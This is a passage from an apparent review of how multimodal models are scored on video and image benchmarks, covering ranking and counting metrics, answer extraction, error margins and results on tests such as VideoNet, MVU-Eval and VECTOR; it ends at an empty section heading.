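If the correct order is ABCD, the answers BACD and DBCA get the same position score, although the first only swaps two neighbouring events and the second swaps the first and last. A single misplaced event can also shift all the others, so DABC scores zero. Scoring by the longest common subsequence penalizes that error less, but a random order of four events scores 60 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for position scoring, so a score of 65 percent would be only slightly better than chance.

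Some researchers use Spearman's correlation, which squares the distance d between each item's predicted and true positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation gives BACD 0.8 and DABC −0.2. As *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) explains, it heavily penalises one item far from its place, whereas tau counts each wrong pair once. When a skill ranking contains ties, testers need a version of either measure that allows for them.

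Exact order and tau can rank models differently. In one category of the test by Shen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash sorted 80 percent of the items perfectly and their own model, ChronoVision, sorted 68 percent. ChronoVision still had the higher average tau, 0.88 against 0.84, because its wrong answers were closer to the correct order. Perfect orders have a tau of 1, so the averages imply a tau of about 0.62 on the items ChronoVision got wrong and 0.22 on those Gemini got wrong. All scores in this category are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests it has only 25 items, so Gemini's lead in exact order may be three items.

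Shen and colleagues prefer exact order because, in a physical process, swapping even two frames breaks the chain of cause and effect. That is reasonable if every pair of frames shows a clear change. If two frames look almost alike, exact order penalizes confusing them as much as reversing the whole video. Average tau can also mislead, because a model that orders half the sequences perfectly and reverses the other half averages 0, the same as random guessing, so it helps to look at how tau is distributed.

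### Counting

Five measures are common for counting tasks. Here ŷ is the predicted count, y the true count and ȳ the average of the true counts:

- Exact match = (1/N) · Σ 1[ŷ = y]
- Off-by-one accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[|ŷ − y| ≤ 1]
- Accuracy within 10 percent = (1/N) · Σ 1[|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.1 · y]
- Mean absolute error = (1/N) · Σ |ŷ − y|
- R-squared = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Exact match accepts only the correct count. Off-by-one accuracy also accepts an answer that misses the first or last repetition, but it is lenient when counts are small. If every clip has one, two or three repetitions, always answering "2" scores 100 percent. The 10 percent tolerance grows with the count, allowing no error for counts below 10 and an error of five at 50. It suits uses where an approximate figure is enough.

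Mean absolute error measures how far off the answers are on average, in repetitions or objects, and lower is better. R-squared compares the model's squared errors with those from always answering the average true count. It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for always giving the average and negative for anything worse. Because it squares the errors, one answer that is off by ten lowers the score as much as 100 answers that are off by one.

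The table compares three hypothetical models on eight clips with true counts of 6, 8, 10, 10, 10, 12, 14 and 20. The first always answers 10, the second always counts one too many, and the third always reports half the true number, as it would if it counted two lunges, one on each leg, as one repetition.

| Model | Exact match | Off-by-one | Within 10% | Mean absolute error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
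| Always answers 10 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 2.75 | −0.10 |
| One too many | 0% | 100% | 75% | 1 | 0.94 |
| Half the true count | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.63 | −1.24 |

The first model's errors are 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 10. They add up to 22, or 2.75 per clip, and their squares add up to 140. The true counts average 11.25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 127.5, so the first model's R-squared is 1 − 140/127.5 = −0.10. The second model's squared errors add up to 8, so its R-squared is 1 − 8/127.5 = 0.94.

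Exact match ranks the model that ignores the video first, with 37.5 percent against 0, while every other measure ranks the model that follows the count first. The model that follows the count evidently registers every repetition, and subtracting one from its answers would correct them. The other model may not have counted anything. Exact match can also reward ignoring the video on real tests, because people favour round numbers. On PushupBench, the exercise test by Li and colleagues, always answering 10 gets 9.9 percent exact match, and they added R-squared to expose such models.

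However, a model can have a negative R-squared even when its answers depend on the video. The third model has the worst R-squared of the three, yet the ordinary correlation between its predicted counts and the true counts is 1, because correlation ignores constant offsets and scaling. A low R-squared with a high correlation suggests that a model tracks the repetitions but counts them in a different unit, while low values on both suggest that it doesn't track them. A scatter plot of predicted against true counts makes the difference easy to see.

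R-squared also depends on how much the true counts vary between clips. If they were 9, 10, 10 and 11, a model that always counted one too many would have an R-squared of −1, although its errors are the same size as before. Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness, because it treats an error of 2 the same whether the true count is 4 or 50. Neither figure can be compared between tests with different ranges of counts.

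Even among strong models, the ranking can depend on the measure. On *CountVideoBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 on exact match (27.6 to 25.7 percent) but trails it with the 10 percent tolerance (55.3 to 70.5 percent). Testers should choose the main measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their own model.

### Getting an answer out of the text

All these formulas take a letter, an order or a number as input, but a model produces text. A program usually extracts the answer from that text, and simple rules fail easily. A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter returns A for "A woman steps back, so the answer is C". The correct count in "10 with each leg, 20 in total, in 40 seconds" is 20, but a rule that takes the first number returns 10 and one that takes the last returns 40.

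One solution is to require a fixed format. Li and colleagues ask for the final count inside a typesetting command that draws a box, which a program can find reliably, but a model that counts correctly and omits the box gets no credit. *CountVideoBench* instead accepts free-form answers, uses a small language model to extract the count, and has people check the results. Checking takes more work, with 16 models answering 2,600 questions each, but it separates counting mistakes from formatting mistakes.

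Output limits can also cut a model off before it gives its answer. In EvOrderBench, Feng and colleagues allow 256 tokens for ordinary models and 4,096 for models in thinking mode, and count any output that is cut off as an error. If a limit is too low, the score partly measures how briefly a model reasons. Testers can check for this by reporting how many outputs were cut off and rerunning those questions with a higher limit.

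Some outputs contain no answer at all. The model may refuse, say "many", or give two different numbers. Suppose a model counts the first four of the eight clips correctly (6, 8, 10 and 10) and refuses to answer the rest (10, 12, 14 and 20). Testers can treat the refusals in three ways:

- If they count refusals as wrong, exact match is 50 percent. This gives no mean absolute error, because a refusal has no distance from the true count.
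- If they record each refusal as a count of zero, exact match is still 50 percent, but mean absolute error is 7 and R-squared is −5.59.
- If they leave refusals out, exact match is 100 percent, mean absolute error is 0 and R-squared is 1.

The third treatment makes a model that avoids every hard clip look perfect. Many tests combine the first and third by counting refusals as wrong in exact match and leaving them out of the average error. *CountVideoBench* does this, and one small model that answered only 1.2 percent of the questions matched GPT-5.4's mean absolute error of 1.7. Tests can fix this by reporting coverage, the share of questions with a usable answer, beside every score. Exact match equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on the answered questions.

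Recording a refusal as zero is rarely sensible for counts, since zero is an answer that the model didn't give. For rankings, scoring an unreadable answer as a tau of 0 gives it the same credit as a random order. In selection tasks, counting refusals as wrong rewards guessing, because a guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. This rule is fair if the frames always contain the answer, but otherwise it penalises a model for correctly saying that it can't tell.

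Very large errors raise a similar problem. If a model counts seven of eight clips correctly but answers 100 for the one with 20 repetitions, its exact match is 87.5 percent, its mean absolute error is 10 and its R-squared is about −49. Li and colleagues leave errors above 50 out of the last two measures because a single extraction failure or wild answer could otherwise dominate them. Here, this would change the mean absolute error to 0 and R-squared to 1. Those scores are right only if the 100 came from the program misreading the model's text, so testers should report how many answers they excluded for each model.

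The answer key can also be lenient. For 27 of the 446 PushupBench clips, where it is unclear what counts as a full repetition, Li and colleagues accept several counts. This is fairer than insisting on one debatable number, but a model is more likely to guess one of three accepted counts than a single one.

### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of clips, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how far the score is likely to be from the one the whole pool would give. For scores of right or wrong, the standard error, the typical size of this difference, is

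SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share right and n the number of questions. In about 95 percent of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

The top score on PushupBench is 42.1 percent on 446 clips. The standard error is √(0.421 × 0.579/446), or 2.3 percentage points, so the score carries a margin of about 4.6 points either way. The second-best model has 39.8 percent, well inside that margin. The margin for the difference between two separately measured scores is larger still, because both vary:

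SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives 3.3 points, which makes the margin about 6.5 points. A lead of 2.3 points therefore doesn't show which model is better. The test would need about 4,600 clips for a two-point lead near this score to exceed its margin.

#### Paired tests

Both models answered the same clips, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Some clips are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell them apart. A paired test uses the difference between the models' scores on each clip, so only the clips on which one is right and the other wrong count in favour of either. If the first model alone is right on b clips and the second alone on c, then the lead is (b − c)/n and

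SE = √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n)

A lead of ten clips out of 446 is 2.2 points. The published scores don't reveal how often the two models disagreed, but this makes all the difference:

| Only the first model right | Only the second model right | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 30 | 20 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 80 | 70 | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |

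In the first row the lead narrowly exceeds its margin, and in the other two rows it could easily be luck. Anyone can run this test if the testers publish each model's answer to each clip, but the two percentages alone are not enough.

Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding false differences. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, a test with a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference in each pair would find 0.75 false differences on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six open models on 1,497 shared text questions and concluded that claims about their ranking hold up only when the analysis both pairs the models' results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

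#### Clips from the same source

The margin of 4.6 points assumes that the clips are independent, but the 446 clips come from 34 workout videos. Clips from one video share a person, a room and a camera angle, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the others. Miller's formula for clustered questions adds a term for this:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different clips from the same video, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, each counted in both orders. If scores on clips from the same video are no more alike than scores on other clips, the sum is close to zero. If a model always got either all or none of a video's clips right, the test would in effect have 34 questions, and the margin would be about 17 points. Even a correlation of 0.1 between scores on clips from the same video would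 widen the margin from 4.6 to about 6.8 points, assuming equal numbers of clips per video. On one reading test, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the simple one.

The same reasoning applies when a script makes nine questions from one video, or when testers ask each question with the options arranged in four ways. The number of independent videos limits the precision, however many questions testers derive from them.

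These formulas don't apply to a measure such as R-squared, which isn't an average over clips, but testers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw videos at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as the test has, then recompute the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the range covering the middle 95 percent of the scores is the interval. EvOrderBench repeats this 5,000 times and keeps questions from the same recording or participant together.

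#### Variation between runs

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same clip. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the error from this randomness. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Four answers on each of 446 clips therefore give a less precise estimate than one answer on each of 1,784 clips.

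Many published results omit error margins, and the margins that are reported are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

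## Selection tests and their results

Recent models name the action in a short clip about as well as lay people do. The models do much worse than people at choosing between several clips or spotting what two images share, even though people find these tasks easier.

### Naming an action

*VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 specialised actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, crochet and neurological examinations. Each action has five clips, and half of the clips last five seconds or less. Paid workers without special expertise found the clips online, and others checked them against a written definition of the action. People who knew the field, or had trained on its clips, then reviewed 620 clips and agreed with 97.6 percent of the labels.

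Each of the 4,000 test questions offers four action names from the same field, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. For the wrong options, language models picked actions that look similar to the right one and removed any that could occur in the same clip. For example, an alley-oop dunk is paired with a put-back dunk rather than a free throw. The table shows the percentage of right answers overall and in three of the seven categories.

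| Model | Overall | Food | Sports | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 92.5 | 67.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0 | 74.5 | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 44.9 | 78.2 | 41.4 | 33.9 |

Lay people scored 68.5 percent, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a weak baseline, because many of them had presumably never heard of the actions. For example, a flip jump and a Salchow in figure skating differ in whether the skater pushes off with the toe pick, and someone who doesn't know this may have to guess even after watching closely. The best open model, a version of Molmo2-4B that Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned on clips of such actions, scored 53.5 percent. The open models in this comparison have at most 8 billion parameters, which may partly explain their lower scores.

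Models probably score high on food because the questions are easier. Yadav and colleagues suspect that models can recognise some food actions from an object alone. A model that sees an air fryer can answer "air-frying" without following what the cook does. Few other actions involve an air fryer, so good distractors are hard to find.

The most common error among commercial models is misperceiving the movement. In an example from the supplement to *VideoNet*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly defined a Biellmann spin, where the skater pulls one foot up behind her head, but wrongly reported that the skater in the clip had grabbed her blade with both hands. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer, but another result also suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main problem. Adding a definition to the prompt raised the scores of three commercial models by about half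 a point and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by two points, while lay people gained 4.5 points.

#### Four options or yes and no

Yadav and colleagues also turned the test into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clip shows a Biellmann spin. Half the clips show the named action and half show a similar one, so guessing would score 50 percent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.0 percent, slightly more than with four options. But after correction for guessing, its score was 44 percent, down from 60 percent with four options. The corrected score also fell from 58 to 38 percent for lay people and from 27 to 19 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

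A likely reason is that four options let a model rule out wrong answers. Someone who isn't sure what a put-back dunk looks like may still pick it after ruling out the other three. With a single name, the model has no alternatives to compare and has to decide whether the clip is close enough. A good score with four options therefore doesn't show that a model could find every put-back dunk in a long recording.

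Whether lay people or GPT-5.4 scored higher depended on the distractors, the clips that don't show the named action. When these showed a similar action, GPT-5.4 scored 72.4 percent and lay people 69.1 percent. When they showed a random action from the same field, the test was easier and lay people led with 81.5 percent to GPT-5.4's 78.8 percent.

#### One frame or the whole clip

The next table gives scores on the yes-or-no questions with only the middle frame, with the whole clip, and with the whole clip plus three example clips of the named action. Human participants had a written definition.

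| | Middle frame | Whole clip | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.2 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| Lay people | – | 69.1 | 82.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.4 points above chance with one frame and only 2.6 points higher with the full clip. GPT-5 gained 6.3 points from the full clip, so it apparently made more use of the movement. One frame is enough to identify some actions, such as a Biellmann spin with its raised leg, but a model that gains as little from movement as Gemini did is probably relying mostly on poses, objects and settings. Its score would be a poor measure of how well it distinguishes actions that look the same in a still.

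The low frame rate could also have limited the gain, but most of GPT-5.4's errors must have another cause. The commercial models received one frame per second, or about five frames of a typical clip, and a skater's take-off can easily fall between two of them. Giving GPT-5.4 four frames per second raised its score by only 2.0 points overall and 2.5 in sports.

#### Examples in the prompt

Three example clips raised the models' scores by about 3 points on average and lay people's scores by 13.6. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost 5. Yadav and colleagues found a similar gap between models and people in an earlier draft, which covered 1,087 actions in 38 fields and used only yes-or-no questions. In that draft, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.8 percent without examples, compared with 50 percent for chance.

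Those averages do not reflect a large change in how the models answered. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 87.4 percent of the clips that showed the named action but on only 44.2 percent of the others, which is worse than chance. It answered "yes" far too often. With three examples, it got 64.5 percent of the first group and 70.8 percent of the second right, but its overall score rose by only 2 points. The examples made it less likely to answer "yes" but not much better at telling the actions apart.

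A small change of wording can have the same effect. When an instruction to allow for natural variation was added to a prompt with three examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 90.1 percent on clips with the action and fell from 74.5 to 53.9 percent on the others, so its overall score hardly changed. People also said "yes" too readily, but examples taught them something about the action itself, and their accuracy rose on both kinds of clip, from 86.5 to 93.4 percent where the action was present and from 51.6 to 71.9 percent where it was not.

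### Describing one person among several

A clip in VideoNet usually has one action to name, but several people in a film scene may be doing different things, so a model must also work out whom the question is about. *FineBench* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 199,420 four-option questions on 64 film excerpts of 15 minutes each. The answers come from AVA, an older collection whose annotators had drawn boxes around people in individual frames and labelled their actions. A program turned the labels into questions about, say, the movement of "the second person from the left". Where possible, it chose similar actions as wrong options, such as clapping when the correct answer was waving.

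The best commercial score is 77.4 percent, by GPT-5-mini, and the best open score is 68.8 percent, by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These figures are not directly comparable, because Faure and colleagues ran the commercial models on only seven of the videos to save money. They did not measure people, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from ambiguous questions or wrong labels. The seven-video subset does allow a fair comparison between GPT-5-mini and some smaller open models:

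| Model | Movement | Interaction with people | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 75.3 | 85.3 |
| MiniCPM-2.6 (8B) | 49.5 | 57.4 | 84.8 |
| SmolVLM (2B) | 48.5 | 48.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5-mini is only half a point better than MiniCPM on actions that involve handling objects, but 26 points better on movement. Objects often make the action easy to guess, since somebody holding a phone to their ear is probably on a call. Posture and social interaction offer fewer such clues, so an average over all three categories understates GPT-5-mini's advantage on the harder part of the task.

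The object questions in the subset also seem unusually easy. MiniCPM got 84.8 percent of them right, compared with 72.8 percent on the full benchmark. On movement questions it did worse in the subset, with 49.5 percent compared with 56.2 percent. Faure and colleagues consider the subset representative because MiniCPM's overall scores are close, at 58.4 and 59.2 percent, but this is partly because the differences between question types cancel out. The subset has 20,143 questions, but they come from seven films, which is a small sample.

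The main error is failing to describe the right person in a crowd. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.7 percent when two people were present and 53.4 percent with ten or more. InternVL-2.5-1B, a much smaller model, fell from a peak of 53.7 percent to 26.9, barely above the chance level of 25. Faure and colleagues used a separate program to find the right person and gave the models that person's location. This added only 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.8 for mPLUG-Owl3-7B. Either the program often found the wrong person too, or much of the difficulty has another cause. People in a crowd also appear smaller and block one another from view.

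Even without the video, three models scored above the 25 percent expected by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 43.5 percent right, InternVL-2.5-8B 33.0 percent and MiniCPM 29.9 percent. Some actions, such as sitting or talking, are probably so common in films that they make good guesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lead over the other open models may therefore come partly from better guessing.

### Choosing among clips

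A model can also pick a clip to match another clip, instead of picking words to match a clip. It then doesn't need to know what the action is called, which removes one of the difficulties in VideoNet. *MVPBench* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes several such tasks among its 14, which have about 5,000 questions in total. A model sees a reference clip and two or three candidates, and has to find the one with the same swimming stroke, dance style or walking person.

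All scores are corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. People averaged 88.9 across all tasks, while GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 31.1. On dance styles, people scored 96.9, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 19.4, and the best open model scored 11.9. With three candidates to choose from, a score of 19.4 corresponds to about 46 percent correct answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

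Models did best at matching two camera views of the same scene, averaging 37.8, compared with 9.5 for sports and 1.5 for dance. A model can match two views by comparing the objects in single frames, but it can't always tell butterfly from breaststroke in swimming that way. The pattern again suggests that models rely on still pictures.

The most common error that Bai and colleagues identify in the matching tasks is picking the first candidate too often. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked it in 78 percent of the sports questions, which have two candidates, and in 68 percent of the questions about filming style, which have three. Bai and colleagues made the first candidate correct less often than the others, which lowers the scores of models that favour it and helps to explain why several models scored below zero. If every position were correct equally often, favouring the first would not affect a guessing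 model's score.

This solution can reward a model for always picking the same position. If the first of two candidates is right 40 percent of the time, always picking the first gives a corrected score of −20 and always picking the second gives +20, although neither requires watching the clips. Rotating the candidates, as VNBench does with its answer options, would give both strategies the same score.

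Models do seem to perform better when they see the clips together. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 60.6 percent on matching tasks when they compared the clips directly, and 46.4 percent when they first described each clip and then compared only the descriptions. Chance was 35.9 percent. A short description can easily omit the detail that distinguishes two dances.

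#### Questions about several videos

*MVU-Eval* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with broader questions about sets of videos, such as which one shows the most chairs or what an editor changed between two versions. It has 1,824 questions in eight categories, with an average of 4.7 videos per question. People scored 93.6 percent, and the chance level is 26 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the models with 58.4 percent in the results table, though the text of the paper gives 56.6. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is the best open model, with 57.1 percent.

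Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is too small to show that it is the better model, and other models score higher in some categories. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is ahead on comparing videos (77.8 to 76.3 percent), GPT-4o on recognising the same object in different videos (54.7 to 47.6), and Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions that need outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport (53.7 to 50.2). Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since the object category has only 126 questions and the comparison category 135. A model's overall rank is therefore of little help in choosing one for a specific task.

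Peng and colleagues' selection of questions also affects the scores. They discarded questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B could all answer, which removed about 35 percent of the original set. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4 percent on the remaining questions. Counting the discarded questions as correct would raise its score to about 73 percent. The filter leaves more room for improvement, but it makes 58.4 percent a misleading estimate of how often the model would answer ordinary questions of this kind correctly. It may also put the three models used as filters at a disadvantage against the others.

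Peng and colleagues analyzed the models' errors and found that models usually identify the objects present but make mistakes about what is happening to them. Most models failed to distinguish a person using a shovel from one only holding it. They also had trouble combining views from cameras on the same car that point in different directions.

To check that the questions require the videos, Peng and colleagues tested VideoLLaMA3-7B with reduced input. It scored 47.5 percent with all the videos, 41.0 percent with written descriptions instead, 34.6 percent with one frame from each video and 16.0 percent with no visual input or descriptions. The 16.0 percent score is below chance because the model often refused to answer, so it doesn't rule out clues in the wording. The small drop with written descriptions suggests that many of the questions this model gets right don't depend on fine visual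 detail.

Newer open models still do much worse on questions about several videos than on questions about one. In *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 68.6 percent of the single-video questions correctly but only 40.8 percent of those about several videos. The scoring rule can account for part of such a drop, because some questions have more than one right option. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 56.3 percent on questions with one right option, and from 64.0 to 41.2 percent on questions with more than one.

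### Choosing across images

Comparing two still images removes movement and timing from the task. If a model can't find a small difference between two photographs, it is unlikely to find one between two frames of a video. *DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) has 765 questions about pairs of high-resolution photographs, made by using an image editor to change or insert small details. Four of the eight tasks are about what differs between the images, and the other four are about what they have in common. The questions don't specify which object to look at. Each question has four substantive options and a fifth stating that there is no visible difference, or nothing visible in common, so chance accuracy is 20 percent.

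People scored 98.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 58.1 and the best open model, TreeVGR-7B, 48.8. These people had unlimited time, whereas the models had to reply with only a letter. When Li and Peng gave people a time limit, their lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank. Models might also do better if they could examine the images for longer.

Li and Peng found that the most common error of both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL was overlooking the relevant detail, which fills less than 5 percent of the image. When Li and Peng cropped the images to the relevant area for a tenth of the questions, Qwen3-VL-8B improved markedly. It improved further when they enlarged the crops to the original image size. The model could evidently recognise many of the details when it didn't have to find them first.

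In one task, the model has to identify objects in two images that belong together, such as a lock in one and its key in the other. People got 97.4 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro got 36.4 percent, but all 11 open models in the results table scored 20.0 percent. The open models mostly answered that the images have nothing in common, which is correct for about a fifth of the questions.

The wording may have encouraged this answer. A lock and a key do not look alike, so a model could reasonably say they have nothing visible in common. People understood what Li and Peng meant, but the result doesn't show that the open models failed to see the lock and the key. Asking the models to list the objects in each image would help settle this.

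### Scores above chance

The table shows scores on each test as percentages, corrected for guessing. The open score for VideoNet is from the fine-tuned Molmo2-4B. The MVPBench scores are for dance matching, and the commercial and open scores for FineBench come from different sets of videos.

| Test | People | Best commercial model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoNet, four options | 58 | 60 | 38 |
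| FineBench | – | 70 | 58 |
| MVPBench, dance matching | 97 | 19 | 12 |
| MVU-Eval | 91 | 44 | 42 |
| DiCoBench | 98 | 48 | 36 |

A model matches people only on VideoNet, where lay people lack the vocabulary to name the actions. On the three tests that people find easy, the best models are 47 to 78 points behind. This is partly because MVPBench and MVU-Eval tested older models than VideoNet did, but Gemini 3 Pro, a more recent model, is still 50 points behind people on DiCoBench. Knowing the names of a thousand actions can make up for weak perception in VideoNet, but it doesn't help much with finding a small change between two photographs.

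## Ranking tests and their results

A model can't put events in order unless it recognises them, so a wrong order sometimes comes from a selection error. The better ordering tests check for this. Recent models order two actions well when the frames show which came first, but most open models also give an order when the frames don't show it. Ranking clips by skill is much harder, and even strong models do only slightly better than guessing.

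### Recognising events and ordering them

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Burn After Reading*, tested 38 models on TempVS, a set of 2,085 picture stories from cartoons, films and photo albums. Most stories have five pictures. The researchers placed these side by side in a single image, so the models had to follow an order from left to right rather than movement in a video. TempVS has three tests:

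- For event relations, the model reads a statement such as "Fred drove his car before he put the groceries on the fence" and answers true or false.
- For sentence ordering, it sees the pictures in order and picks the right order for a shuffled set of sentences from five options.
- For image ordering, it reads the text in order and picks the right order for the shuffled pictures, again from five options.

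Each question comes with a grounding check, in which the model must match every event description to its picture. A model that finds both pictures but misjudges the statement recognised the events but failed to relate them, while one that judges the statement correctly without finding the pictures may have guessed. Song and colleagues therefore report accuracy on all questions and on those where the model matched every description correctly. If recognition were the main problem, the second score should be much higher. The table shows both scores for GPT-4o and for InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, the best model on the two ordering tests. The ordering scores are for the stories' full captions.

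| Test | Chance | People | GPT-4o, all | GPT-4o, checks passed | InternVL2.5, all | InternVL2.5, checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-event relations | 50 | 82.5 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Three-event relations | 50 | 81.6 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| Sentence ordering | 20 | 89.3 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 86.3 | 96.4 |
| Image ordering | 20 | 77.9 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

GPT-4o found both pictures for 60.3 percent of the two-event statements, but it judged only 60.1 percent of that subset correctly, or 20 percent after correction for guessing. Failing to recognise the events therefore explains little of its error. In sentence ordering, InternVL2.5 did much better on the stories where it passed every check, which suggests that recognition matters more in that task. But it passed every check for only 26 percent of the stories, and those probably have more distinct pictures,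 which would also make them easier to order. Better recognition alone might therefore raise the score by less than this difference suggests.

The event relation test may also be harder than it looks because the researchers discarded questions that at least two of three text-only models answered correctly. The remaining statements are more likely to have wording that suggests the wrong answer, which could also mislead the many multimodal models built on the same text models.

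The best five models also answered "true" too often. On statements with "before", their average accuracy was 67.8 percent when the statement was true and 59.7 percent when it was false. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B answered "true" to almost every three-event statement with "later" and "finally". Among two-event statements, the gap was widest when the statement was two consecutive sentences with no word for time, with 72.9 percent accuracy for true statements and 34.4 percent for false ones. These items are questionable because each sentence in "Fred put the groceries on the fence. Fred drove his car." is accurate in either order, so a careful reader might call the statement true.

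Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 61.5 to 81.4 percent on sentence ordering and from 23.0 to 33.8 percent on image ordering. Its score on two-event statements rose by only 2 points.

### Unrelated events in one video

Many everyday activities have a usual order, which a model can learn from text. *What Happens When*, which found that models keep most of their accuracy on existing benchmarks after shuffling, also tests how much they rely on this knowledge. The researchers took instructional videos with three to six events and rearranged the events. In one video, someone arranges stones in a circle, lights pine needles and ends up with ashes. GPT-4o gave this order correctly, but it gave the same order after the researchers swapped the stones and the ashes.

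On one collection of such videos, GPT-4o's exact-order score fell from 40.8 to 2.1 percent after the events were rearranged. When it got a video right only in the original order, it gave the same answer for the rearranged version 80 percent of the time. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was 93 percent.

VECTOR, the benchmark that accompanies this experiment, joins unrelated clips so that no order is more plausible than another. A video might show somebody swimming and then somebody eating spaghetti. All the models tested recognise single actions more than 90 percent of the time. In the main task, they must name four or eight events in order, choosing from a list of 20. In the table, "events named" is the share of the eight events that the model listed in any order, and "named in order" is the longest common subsequence as a share of the eight.

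| | Exact order, four events | Exact order, eight events | Events named, eight events | Named in order, eight events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 51.7 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 59.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.0 | 0.3 | 79.6 | 57.9 |

The last two columns suggest that GPT-4o's drop from 80 to 52 percent came from missing or misnaming events, though VECTOR interprets it as a failure to keep track of longer sequences. GPT-4o put nearly all the events it named in the right order. If it named each of eight events correctly 92.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would name all eight correctly in 53 percent of the lists (0.924⁸ ≈ 0.53), which is close to its actual score. LLaVA-OneVision does have trouble with order, since it named 80 percent of the events but had only 58 percent in the right sequence.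 Each event in the longer videos also got only half as many frames, because the models received 32 frames for each video.

In another VECTOR task, the model has to give the position of a particular event. GPT-4o listed all eight events in the correct order in 52 percent of videos but gave the right position for a single event in only 46 percent. A correct list would show the position of every event, so GPT-4o apparently answered some of these questions without working out the list. When it had to give the positions of three events at once, its score fell to 7 percent, while people scored 80 percent. Position tasks also require counting the events that come before, so they don't test ordering alone.

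Models also struggled to spot an event that breaks a repeating pattern, such as someone eating ice cream in a video that otherwise alternates between swimming and eating spaghetti. People found the odd event 80 to 95 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 11 to 22 percent, while random guessing would score 10 to 14 percent.

### When the frames don't settle the order

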